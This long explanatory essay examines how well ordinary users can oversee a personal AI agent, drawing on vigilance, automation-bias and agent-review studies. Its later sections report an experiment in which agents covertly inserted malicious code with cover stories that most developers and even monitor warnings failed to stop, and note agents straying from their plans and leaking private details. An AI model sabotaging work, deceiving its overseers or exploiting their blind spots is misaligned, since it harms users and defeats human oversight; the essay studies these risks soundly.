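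A period of frequent threats can improve screeners' detection even after threats become rare again. In a later study, airport screeners searched five sets of bags, with threats rare in all but the fourth. They found a larger share of the threats in the fourth set and kept some of that improvement in the fifth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Airports also make screeners see threats more often in daily work, using software that adds images of fictional threats to about 1–4% of real bags, according to Buser (2023) in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. The added images also show how many threats each screener catches.

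Rewards can also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although prevalence still had a stronger influence than reward. Planted cases have limits too, and in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* they did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

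The maker of a personal agent could copy the airports by planting fake harmful actions in the user's log. If Maria's agent takes 60 actions a day, planting them at the airports' rate would put one or two in her log on most days. This would probably make her better at checking, but it would also frighten her several times a week with payments that never happened, and take up time she bought the agent to save.

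### A daily log and a live agent

The prevalence effect is a better model for reading a log than the vigilance decrement, because someone who opens a log once a day and reads 60 lines in a few minutes isn't keeping a long watch. The lines also stay in view, and in 1971 the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded from the research up to then that detection doesn't fall with time when signals remain in view.

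But it may not be a perfect one, because Maria rarely learns what she has missed. In many laboratory studies, people find out after every image whether they were right, and since targets are rare, they mostly hear that they were right to report nothing. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in threshold with such feedback than without it. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found the usual prevalence effect among 106 people who received feedback, but no reliable effect on misses among 98 who did not. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead widen their idea of a target as real ones become scarce. A user without feedback might likewise start to suspect ordinary charges.

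So the laboratory figures may overstate how much rarity alone affects a log reader, but some effect is still likely. Screening radiologists seldom get immediate feedback either, and they missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work. They also knew what they were looking for, while Maria has to recognise harms she may never have imagined. She also has another reason to skim, because people come to trust an agent that usually works.

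Watching a live agent is closer to Mackworth's task. The agent opens a page, clicks and moves on, and the user has to notice the wrong click as it happens. Research in the 1970s linked loss of sensitivity to tasks in which events came at least every 2.5 seconds and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard. Maria would face similar conditions if she followed a fast agent through a booking site while remembering the right date. Later work found sensitivity losses in a wider range of tasks, so slowing the agent down might not prevent them.

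A Carnegie Mellon University study of simulated video surveillance suggests how the two effects combine. People who watched for two hours missed about 45% of threats when there were only two, but 25% when there were 25 threats. Most of the missed events were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon*. Short breaks should help someone watching live. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection.

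The decline seen in the clock experiments often shrinks or disappears in real work, which is a serious objection to applying them there. The European Union limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, but Buser found that screeners could keep up their performance for an hour in the laboratory, with or without breaks. In a four-month field study at a European airport, screeners' catch rate fell the longer they worked only when they had to inspect many images per minute. In both studies, time on the task seemed to shift the screeners' threshold without reducing their sensitivity.

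The evidence from screeners is a good reason not to assume that everyone's attention collapses after half an hour, but it is weaker evidence that Maria's won't. Screeners are trained, must make a decision about every bag, and have planted threats to find. A person watching an agent book a flight has none of this and can stop paying attention without missing a required response. The objection also concerns time on watch more than rarity, and the radiologists missed many cancers during ordinary clinical work.

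### One real alarm in 626

When harmful actions are rare, even a reader whose attention never slipped would raise mostly false alarms. The earlier example had 5 harmful actions in 1,000. Suppose there is only one in 10,000, and Maria has the same 80% catch rate and 5% false alarm rate. Out of 10,000 actions, she can expect 0.8 true alarms (1 × 0.8) and about 500 false ones (9,999 × 0.05), so only about one alarm in 626 would be real.

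At 60 actions a day, a harm occurs about every 167 days. Maria also raises three false alarms a day. If each takes two minutes to look into, she spends about 21 hours on false alarms for every harm she finds. That may be worth it for a leaked passport, but it's too much time for a duplicate payment of 284 euros.

She will probably start to require stronger evidence before she flags a plan, and we can use signal detection theory to estimate how many more harmful plans she will miss as a result. A catch rate of 80% with 5% false alarms corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.49. The table keeps that sensitivity fixed and changes only her threshold for flagging a plan.

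| False alarms Maria puts up with | False alarm rate | Catch rate | Alarms per real harm | Time between catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a day | 5% | 80% | 626 | 208 days |
| About 4 a week | 1% | 56% | 178 | 296 days |
| 1 a month | 0.06% | 22% | 26 | 760 days |

If she will tolerate only one false alarm a month, she misses nearly four harms in five, even though she reads the log as carefully and as well as before. Saving time this way is reasonable when harm is so rare, though it looks much less reasonable if the harm she misses is the one involving the passport.

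Maria won't learn much from experience about whether she chose well. Buser estimates that measuring one screener's performance with acceptable reliability takes around 100 planted threats. At one harm every 167 days, Maria would need about 46 years to encounter that many, even if somebody told her about each one she missed.

A shorter list would help more. Suppose the fixed rule for selecting log entries cut her 60 daily lines to six without dropping any harmful ones. One line in 1,000 would then be harmful. Even then, with the original 80% catch rate and 5% false alarm rate, only one alarm in 63 would be real, and she would have a false alarm about every three days. The gain also depends on the rule keeping the harmful lines.

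## Why people stop checking a system that usually works

Unlike radiologists and baggage screeners, who do their own searching, Maria has handed the job to an agent that nearly always gets it right. This gives her some reason to leave the log closed or to read only the agent's summary. Researchers have studied both habits for decades, mostly in flight simulators.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less when it usually works. Automation bias means following the system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. If Maria stops opening the log after a month of good bookings, she has become complacent. If she opens the ticket, sees a date in July and still tells Tom to expect her in June because the agent's summary says so, she shows automation bias. Of the five conditions for a catch, complacency mostly makes her less likely to open the record, and bias makes her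 less likely to recognise the harm once she has noticed it.

Complacency and automation bias are hard to separate in practice. When Maria overlooks a second charge because the summary doesn't mention it, either term would fit. In their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) treat them as overlapping effects in which attention plays the central role.

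The usual explanation is that each check takes time and almost always finds nothing, so every good booking makes the next check look less worthwhile. Maria spends the time on something else, which is why she has an agent. Because she checks less, she also knows less about which card the agent is using or what she told it in May. When something goes wrong, she is less able to make sense of an odd line in the log than she would have been in the first week.

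### An aid that failed at a steady rate

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues tested 24 adults on a simulated flight with three tasks. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks, while software monitored four gauges and corrected any malfunction it detected. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. When the software missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press a key.

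For one group, the software's reliability never changed. In every ten-minute block, it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions for half of these people and 9 of the 16 for the rest. For the other group, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. This second group was soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions that the software missed, while the first group's detection rate stayed low. When the researchers turned the software off for the last 20 minutes, the first group improved but still didn't catch up with the second.

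In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied 40 people in two experiments. After about 20 minutes, people whose software had constant reliability were catching fewer of its failures than people whose software varied in reliability. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. The usual decline in attention during long monitoring, called the vigilance decrement, therefore doesn't fully explain the poor detection. It appeared when people had other work to do, as people who use an agent to save time nearly always do.

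Oddly, whether the software missed two malfunctions per block or seven made no significant difference within the constant group, but a real difference could easily go undetected in a study this small. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring the tendency toward complacency, cites later research in which people detected more failures when reliability was lower, but still fewer than when they did the whole job by hand.

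A good personal agent is far more reliable than either version of the software. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, Maria could use the agent for months without seeing a failure. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that people working with systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of an error. The finding about variable reliability has no obvious use in a product, since nobody would buy an agent that was deliberately made less reliable some of the time. An agent may well be better at booking flights than at handling refunds, but that difference helps Maria only if she knows which tasks it does less well.

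### Following the aid against the gauges

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Skitka describes the same design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

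An omission error means missing a problem because the aid didn't report it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. A commission error means following a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. Although the gauges on the same screen were perfectly accurate, students with the aid made this error an average of 3.92 times out of six, and nearly a quarter of them made it all six times.

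Even so, the aid improved their overall score, from about 84 correct responses to 89. The report's averages make it possible to split up that gain:

| Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 the aid handled correctly | 71.9 | 83.0 | +11.2 |
| 6 the aid failed to announce | 5.8 | 3.6 | −2.3 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 6.0 | 2.1 | −3.9 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 | +5.0 |

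The aid led to about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed. If a mistake on one of those 12 events had done more than about 1.8 times the damage of an ordinary mistake, the students would have been better off without the aid. Human factors researchers compare this pattern to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) explains the analogy as meaning that more automation improves routine work but makes people worse at monitoring for failures and reacting to them.

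On average, the students underrated the aid. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes such underrating as common with imperfect aids. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. Maria could likewise believe that her agent makes mistakes and still treat checking as the agent's job. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" for a similar reason, arguing that it encourages remedies such as training, which don't address every cause of the errors.

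Skitka's second study tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Working with a partner made no significant difference to either kind of error, which gives little reason to expect much from asking someone else to look over the same screen. Putting the word "Verify" next to every instruction made no significant difference either, nor did telling participants in training that they must check each one. As with Mackworth's observers, telling people to be careful did little. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omission errors.

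### Experts, busy people and people with a stake

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners, that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias. Skitka's result suggests that the claim about training is slightly too strong, since one kind of training reduced one kind of error by about a third.

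Expertise helps somewhat. In a 1998 study, pilots with around 440 hours of flying experience detected more automation failures than people who weren't pilots, but both groups showed complacency. When pilots in another study received a false automated alert with an instruction to shut down an engine, all of them shut it down. The same pilots insisted in interviews that they would never respond to such an alert that way, so what Maria says she would check may be a poor guide to what she actually checks.

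Workload has a clearer effect. People become complacent most often when they monitor an automated task while doing manual ones, as in the 1993 experiments. This suggests that the same user might check an agent's work quite well on a quiet Sunday but barely at all between two meetings.

More recent evidence suggests that the student experiments may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine paid online workers to do tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no evidence of bias tested experts on tasks suited to their work. Three of the nine also did this, and they found much weaker evidence of bias than the others. The survey suggests that many participants had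 no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

Maria has an incentive to check, because it's her money and her friend's wedding, and she knows her own calendar better than anyone. Both should make her harder to mislead about a date than a student is about a simulated gauge. They help much less with a line about account permissions, where she has as much at stake but may not know it.

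### Losing track of what the agent is doing

Even a user who decides to check may no longer know enough to do it well. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task, had an expert system (a program that applies rules to reach decisions) do some of the work, and then made the system fail. People made decisions more slowly after the failure when they had poor situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was going on. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from working through the problem to passively receiving the result.

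This is the out-of-the-loop problem. People find it harder to detect a failure, and harder to understand the system's state once they have. One of Endsley's examples is an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have lost track of which mode the autopilot was in, and so set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead of an angle of 3.3 degrees.

If Maria had compared the fares herself, she would know that the Friday flights cost nearly 300 euros and the Sunday ones about half that. A charge of 140 euros would look wrong to her at once, but it would look like a bargain if she had only ever seen a message that the flight was booked.

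The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave people to watch for the unexpected and step in when the machine fails. Research on vigilance shows that people are bad at this kind of watching, and they get worse at stepping in because the machine now does the routine work on which they used to practise. Bainbridge concluded that operators of highly automated systems need more training than before, although automation appears to make their job easier.

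Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to AI agents and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to pursue a goal while supervising an agent that produces material faster than anyone can review it, so they fall back on shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Relying on the agent also gives the user less practice at looking for evidence and questioning it, which makes them less able to check the agent without those shortcuts.

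Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. A developer might treat users' approvals as a sign that the agent did well and train the next version on them. Tired users approve quickly when a summary is confident and easy to skim, so training could favour such summaries even if nobody intended it, which would make the next round of approvals quicker still. They present this as a risk and do not show that it has occurred in a product.

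Much of their evidence about lost skills comes from programmers, essay writers and people's own accounts of their work. It may not apply well to Maria, who booked perhaps two flights a year before she had an agent and can still read a date. Losing context is a more serious problem for her, because it can happen after only a few weeks of not looking at the agent's records.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Their remedies also suit workplaces better than homes. An employer can rotate reviewers, enforce breaks and make sure that whoever checks the work doesn't benefit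 from approving it. Maria has no one else to check her agent's work, and she has a reason to approve it because she wants the flight.

### When skipping the log is sensible

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missing a fault doesn't by itself show complacency. Someone with several things to watch should look less often at the ones that rarely go wrong, so even a person who divides their attention in the best possible way will be looking elsewhere when some faults occur. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and find that they looked less.

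Few of the classic experiments did this. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempted it by building a model that scores the efficiency of each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation, then applying the model to existing data. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, which fits complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, when growing complacency should have made it less so.

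In the 1992 experiment, the researchers had told participants to focus on steering and fuel, so those who neglected the gauges were partly following instructions. But the constant group, which caught fewer failures, did no better at steering or fuel management than the other group. There was therefore no sign that it had traded detection for better performance on those tasks, though the sample was only 24 participants.

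For a user deciding whether to read today's log, the question of how often to look comes down to one comparison. Reading is worthwhile if its cost is lower than

Expected saving = p × C × s × L

Here p is the chance that a harm has occurred since the last reading, C is the user's catch rate, s is the share of the loss that the user can still prevent after catching the harm, and L is the loss. Suppose Maria spends three minutes reading her 60 daily lines and six more checking her three false alarms. If she values her time at 20 euros an hour, each reading costs her 3 euros. Her catch rate is 80%, as before, and the other figures are again illustrative.

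| Harm | How often | Loss | Share she can still save | Expected saving per daily reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline charges her twice | Every 167 days | €284 | All | €1.36 |
| Agent sends a house deposit to a fraudster | Every 10 years | €50,000 | Half | €5.48 |
| Agent sends her passport scan to a stranger | Every 10 years | €20,000 | A tenth | €0.44 |

If duplicate charges were the only danger, Maria would be right not to read the log. Reading it every day would take about 1,100 euros' worth of her time each year and save her about 500 euros. She would miss some charges, but, as Moray and Inagaki argue, that wouldn't make her complacent.

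Reading is worthwhile only because of the deposit, even though the deposit is at risk far less often. One reading covers all three harms, so it saves an expected 7.28 euros in total with the deposit and only 1.80 without it. Reading is even more worthwhile if losing 50,000 euros would ruin her, because most people will pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin. The passport scan adds little to the savings because little of that loss can still be prevented.

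The result also depends heavily on the cost of reading. If software reliably cut the log to the six lines that matter, reading it would cost about 30 cents and would be worthwhile just to check for duplicate charges. A user who skips a 60-line log but reads a six-line one may be acting sensibly both times.

The rational defence works only if Maria knows p. On these figures, reading the log to protect the deposit alone is worthwhile if such a loss happens more often than about once in 18 years, but she can't learn from experience whether it happens on average once in ten years or once in thirty. If it is once in ten, about 74% of users who never open the log will still go three years without losing a deposit, and each of those years will seem to confirm that they were right not to bother. People may not follow changes in reliability well even when they can see them. In the experiment in *The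 Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants received immediate feedback on their performance, but their trust in an automated aid still didn't follow changes in its reliability.

Maria can tell when she has a lot to lose, though, even without a good estimate of the agent's reliability. A deposit is at risk only while the agent can reach the money, so she could reasonably ignore the log all spring and then read every line in the week she buys a house.

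## What happened when people reviewed an agent's work

Even if Maria reads every line, she may not find the harm. Researchers measure how much people find by planting errors in an agent's work, asking people to review it and counting the errors they catch. Many participants have been programmers, partly because researchers can easily check whether code is right. A few experiments have tested members of the public on everyday tasks.

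### Checks that could not expose the error

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. The code had to handle everyday records, such as class timetables, attendance lists and members' bills. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it was wrong and failed an automatic test, with a comment that explained the problem. In the last two, it was wrong but passed the test, which the researchers call a silent defect. They had told participants that the test covered only basic functions and that wrong code could pass it.

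Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a recorded outcome (39%). When they failed, they had usually done some checking. The table shows how far they got.

| What participants did | Tasks | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 | 92% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 62% |
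| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed the defect | 26 | 87% |

People fixed two more defects in other ways. They failed most often, by far, when choosing what to check. In 23 tasks, they ran only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.

The billing task shows why this wasn't enough. The agent had to work out what each member owed, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example might not reveal this error, and a sensible test with a cancelled charge might not either. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. Maria could make the same kind of mistake by checking only the name on her ticket. That check is useful, but it wouldn't reveal that the flight is in July.

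The 39% figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed the billing defect in 9 of 12 tasks, but only one person in 12 fixed a timetable defect that merged back-to-back classes. The figure also depends on the participants' programming experience. Beginners fixed 16.7% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

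Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, far more than in ordinary use. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so the same participants would probably have done worse at a realistic defect rate. On the other hand, nobody was going to use the code, and one participant admitted making less effort because the tasks felt low stakes.

### Confidence after a miss

Participants' confidence ratings gave almost no indication of which code needed a second look. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement. Of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix, 34 (79%) came with a rating of 4 or 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. On the timetable task, which 11 of 12 people failed, it was 4.08.

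A better display may not solve this. In a small trial described in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who missed an error were more confident in the agent when they used a redesigned display than when they used the old one.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than how sure they felt. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. Ratings from different people were hard to compare, because one person's 4 could be another's 3. Maria might therefore learn more by asking whether she checked this booking as carefully as she usually does than by asking whether she feels sure. But finding a defect may have made people feel more thorough, which could explain part of the difference in ratings.

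After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their code had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4% in the second round. They went beyond the required test about as often as before, but more of their checks addressed the right risk, and they interpreted the results better. Some of the gain may have come from practice. Seeing proof of their earlier mistakes barely lowered their average confidence on these tasks, which fell from 4.17 to 4.09.

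A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came right after a task that had failed its test, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When they had completed one correct task in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. If the effect is real, an occasional failure would do little to keep users of reliable agents careful, because they will nearly always see a long run of successes before the next one.

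### Sabotage during a five-hour job

A silent defect is an accident, so the agent has no reason to mislead anyone about it. *Coding With "Enemy"*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested developers against deliberate sabotage. More than 100 developers each worked for about five hours with an agent that helped with the job but also tried to insert malicious code. Each agent was based on one of four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

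Of these developers, 94% failed to detect the sabotage. Based on the developers' feedback, the researchers attributed this to very little code review, a plausible cover story and too much trust in the agent. The sabotage succeeded less often in a version of the experiment where a safety monitor warned developers about the code, but 56% of participants still accepted the malicious code.

Sabotage should be harder to catch than an ordinary mistake, because an agent has no cover story for a mistake and may answer honestly if a reviewer asks about it. But the gap between this 94% and the 61% of silent defects that participants failed to fix doesn't measure how much harder, because the tasks and the participants differed. Five hours of shared work is closer to normal use than a series of short exercises, and gives people more time to start trusting the agent.

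With a monitor's warning, users largely don't have to notice the problem themselves, but they still have to recognise that the warning is right. More than half of these developers didn't act on it, even though they could read the code in question. Maria couldn't read it, so she would have to choose between trusting the monitor and trusting the agent's explanation. The 56% figure would probably also depend on how often the monitor had raised false alarms.

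### How developers check when nobody is testing them

People may behave differently in an experiment than at work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, nearly all of whom used coding agents several times a week. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most of their checking came afterwards, and they described four shortcuts:

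- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Plans and passing tests are unreliable evidence that an agent did its work correctly. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that coding agents often depart from their plans, and every silent defect in *Looks Fine to Me* passed its test. Skimming can catch an error that stands out, but a duplicate charge looks exactly like a legitimate one.

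The fourth shortcut is the most worrying for ordinary users, because it means people check least where they are least able to spot a mistake. One developer released a feature written in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and it all "looked legit". Maria would be in a similar position if her agent told her which visa she needed.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary because agents produce so much work. Their view has some merit, since an agent may change other parts of the code each time a developer asks for a correction, and a careful reviewer then has to start again. Some developers did read every line when colleagues depended on the code, but let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

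These are the developers' own accounts. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. A personal agent that works all day would leave much more to review.

### Editing a plan does not show whether to trust it

Many agents show a plan before they act. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether users judge a plan better when they work on it. The 248 participants, recruited online, each worked through six everyday tasks with an assistant based on GPT-3.5, in a simulation with invented accounts. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action as it came up, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. For every task, the researchers asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

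Three of the original plans were correct and three were flawed. The table shows the results for the 63 people who could neither change the plans nor help the assistant carry them out, so that all of them judged the same plans.

| Task | Original plan | Participants who trusted it | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
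| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book a return flight | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Trust stayed between 79% and 94%, while the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. If we count distrust of a flawed plan as a catch and distrust of a correct plan as a false alarm, people caught 14% of flawed plans and raised false alarms on about 13% of correct ones. That gives a d′, a measure of how well people told the two apart, of roughly 0.06, barely better than guessing.

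A flawed plan can still work, as the credit card task shows, so some people who trusted one were right about the outcome. But nobody in this group got a correct outcome on the currency task, although 89% had trusted the plan. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and also sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions into one step, but the software could carry out only one action per step, so one exchange never happened. The plan covered the whole request in tidy numbered lines, and He and colleagues think this kind of plausibility misled people.

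Being able to edit the plan didn't help people judge it. In all four groups, people's trust matched the plan's quality about half the time. Someone who trusted all six original plans without reading them would have been right exactly half the time.

Editing repaired some plans but damaged others. In the groups that could edit, 10% to 13% of participants got the currency task right. Success on the alarm task fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan and the assistant then ran it without supervision. Those who edited plans were less confident in them and found the work more demanding, but were no better at telling good plans from bad.

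Approving each action helped more consistently. The plan for the Japan trip was sound, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could step in at that point, success rose from 6% to 23%, though most trips still came out wrong. People could compare a specific itinerary with specific instructions, which is easier than imagining how a plan might go wrong.

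GPT-3.5 was a weak model by today's standards, so its failure rates are a poor guide to those of current agents. The result about trust is more likely to hold for current agents, because newer models write plans that are at least as plausible. The participants also had little at stake, since the bonus was only five pence for each good plan or correct result.

### What people overlook while they watch

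Sometimes the website causes the problem by using dark patterns, which are designs that push people towards choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a box already ticked to share their data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people each completed eight tasks alone and oversaw Operator, OpenAI's browser agent at the time, on the other eight. They oversaw it by watching recordings of the agent, which they could pause before letting it continue or skipping the rest.

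People avoided the dark pattern 72% of the time when they worked alone and 85% when they oversaw the agent, on average across the 16 sites. Tang and colleagues write that oversight reduced the risk in 14 of the 16 tasks, but in their figures the avoidance rate rose in ten, stayed the same in four and fell in two. Only about 11 people did each task under each condition, so one person could change a task's rate by roughly nine percentage points.

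Much of the improvement may have come from the agent. When the researchers ran Operator by itself, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those 11 sites, people who oversaw it avoided the dark pattern about 98% of the time, and could often do so just by letting the agent continue. On the other five, they avoided it only 54% of the time, compared with 33% when they worked alone. Oversight seems to have helped on these five sites, but it worked least well when the person had to decide.

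Some people also avoided a dark pattern without noticing it, because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This counted as a success because every site contained a dark pattern. On ordinary websites, some of these interruptions would be false alarms, but the experiment couldn't measure them because it included no harmless sites.

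Watching the agent narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they oversaw and 59% of those they did themselves. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, but later returned to the site and decided they were probably the wrong ones.

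An action log has the same weakness, because it usually leaves out the options the agent didn't choose. If Maria sees a charge of 284 euros for a flight that lands on Friday, she can confirm that the flight meets her conditions, but she can't tell that a 210-euro flight landed an hour earlier or that the website had hidden it at the bottom of the page.

### What carries over to people without technical skills

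Maria would probably do worse than the programmers on technical harms. Beginners who could read simple Python fixed only one silent defect in six, and she can't read it at all. More experience with agents may not help her either. It didn't help the programmers, and in the experiment on daily assistants, people with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the assistant had succeeded.

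But many things a personal agent does take no technical skill to judge. Maria knows her friends, roughly what she can afford and how many tickets she wanted. She set the requirements herself, whereas the programmers had to learn theirs from a written brief. When one of the imitation shops slipped an extra item into the basket, 70% of people working alone noticed and corrected it. One explained that they had meant to buy only one.

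In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), users of web agents often stepped in when an action clashed with a preference they had never mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste. They only realised they should have specified it when they saw the agent going against it. A programmer reviewing the same purchase for them would not have known about the preference and so would have had no reason to object.

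People can also check everyday work fairly well when checking is their only job. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) asked 14 people at a university to verify an agent's answers to questions such as how much a family would save with a museum membership. Half of the answers were wrong, so accepting every answer would have scored 50%. With ordinary source links and a list of the agent's steps, participants submitted the right answer in 42 of 56 trials (75%). However, half of the participants came from computing or engineering, and everyone had up to five minutes to check each answer, which Maria won't spend on each of her 60 daily lines.

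People can still miss errors in subjects they know well, though. Eleven of 12 programmers missed the defect that merged a class ending at ten with another starting at ten. They would surely have recognised the error in a printed timetable, but here they first had to think of testing for it. Maria's advantage is therefore greatest when the record shows her the wrong detail, such as an incorrect date, amount or recipient.

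Messages are a harder case because Maria may not be thinking about privacy when she reads a draft, even though she knows the facts and the people. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, tested this with 300 adults in the United States. Each person imagined a situation, such as replying to their mother's question about work, and wrote a message. They then read an agent's version, which included sensitive details such as confidential company information, and said whether they preferred their own draft, the agent's or both equally. The researchers listed the sensitive details and asked how harmful it would be to share them only after people had chosen.

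On average, people's own drafts disclosed 15.7% of the details they later rated as harmful, while the versions they found acceptable disclosed 55.0%. The second figure falls to 38.4% if we count the agent's draft only when people preferred it outright, which is still more than double the rate in their own drafts. Only 28.3% of participants rejected the agent's draft and gave privacy as a reason. This isn't quite the share of people who caught a harmful disclosure, because some of the others saw no harm in sharing the details.

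Many of the rest had judged the drafts on tone or wording. People might be more careful with their own secrets than they were in these made-up situations, and current agents might disclose less than the ones tested, which used models from 2024 or earlier. The researchers had also asked people which message they preferred, without asking them to look for anything private. But a user approving an email is in much the same position. Maria may know that her manager shouldn't hear about her job interview and still approve a friendly, well-written reply that mentions it.

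## How the display changes what people find

Control rooms and cockpits produce far more information than anyone can read, so their designers follow rules about what to show first. They show exceptions before routine events. A gauge shows its reading against a limit, such as the start of a red zone, so the operator doesn't have to remember the limit. They use few alarms, and each one gives the operator useful information. The first screen gives an overview, and the operator opens the details when something looks wrong.

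All four rules would change how Maria's agent presents its work. A wrong date would appear above the fare comparison, and the 284 euros would appear next to the 300 she allowed. The agent would alert her to a message to a stranger, but not to every message. She would start with a half-page summary of the trip and could open the log entry behind any item. But pilots are trained to read such displays and Maria isn't, so experiments with agents are a better guide to what would help her, even though they are small.

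### Three studies of one agent's trace

Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. Its trace contains a plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

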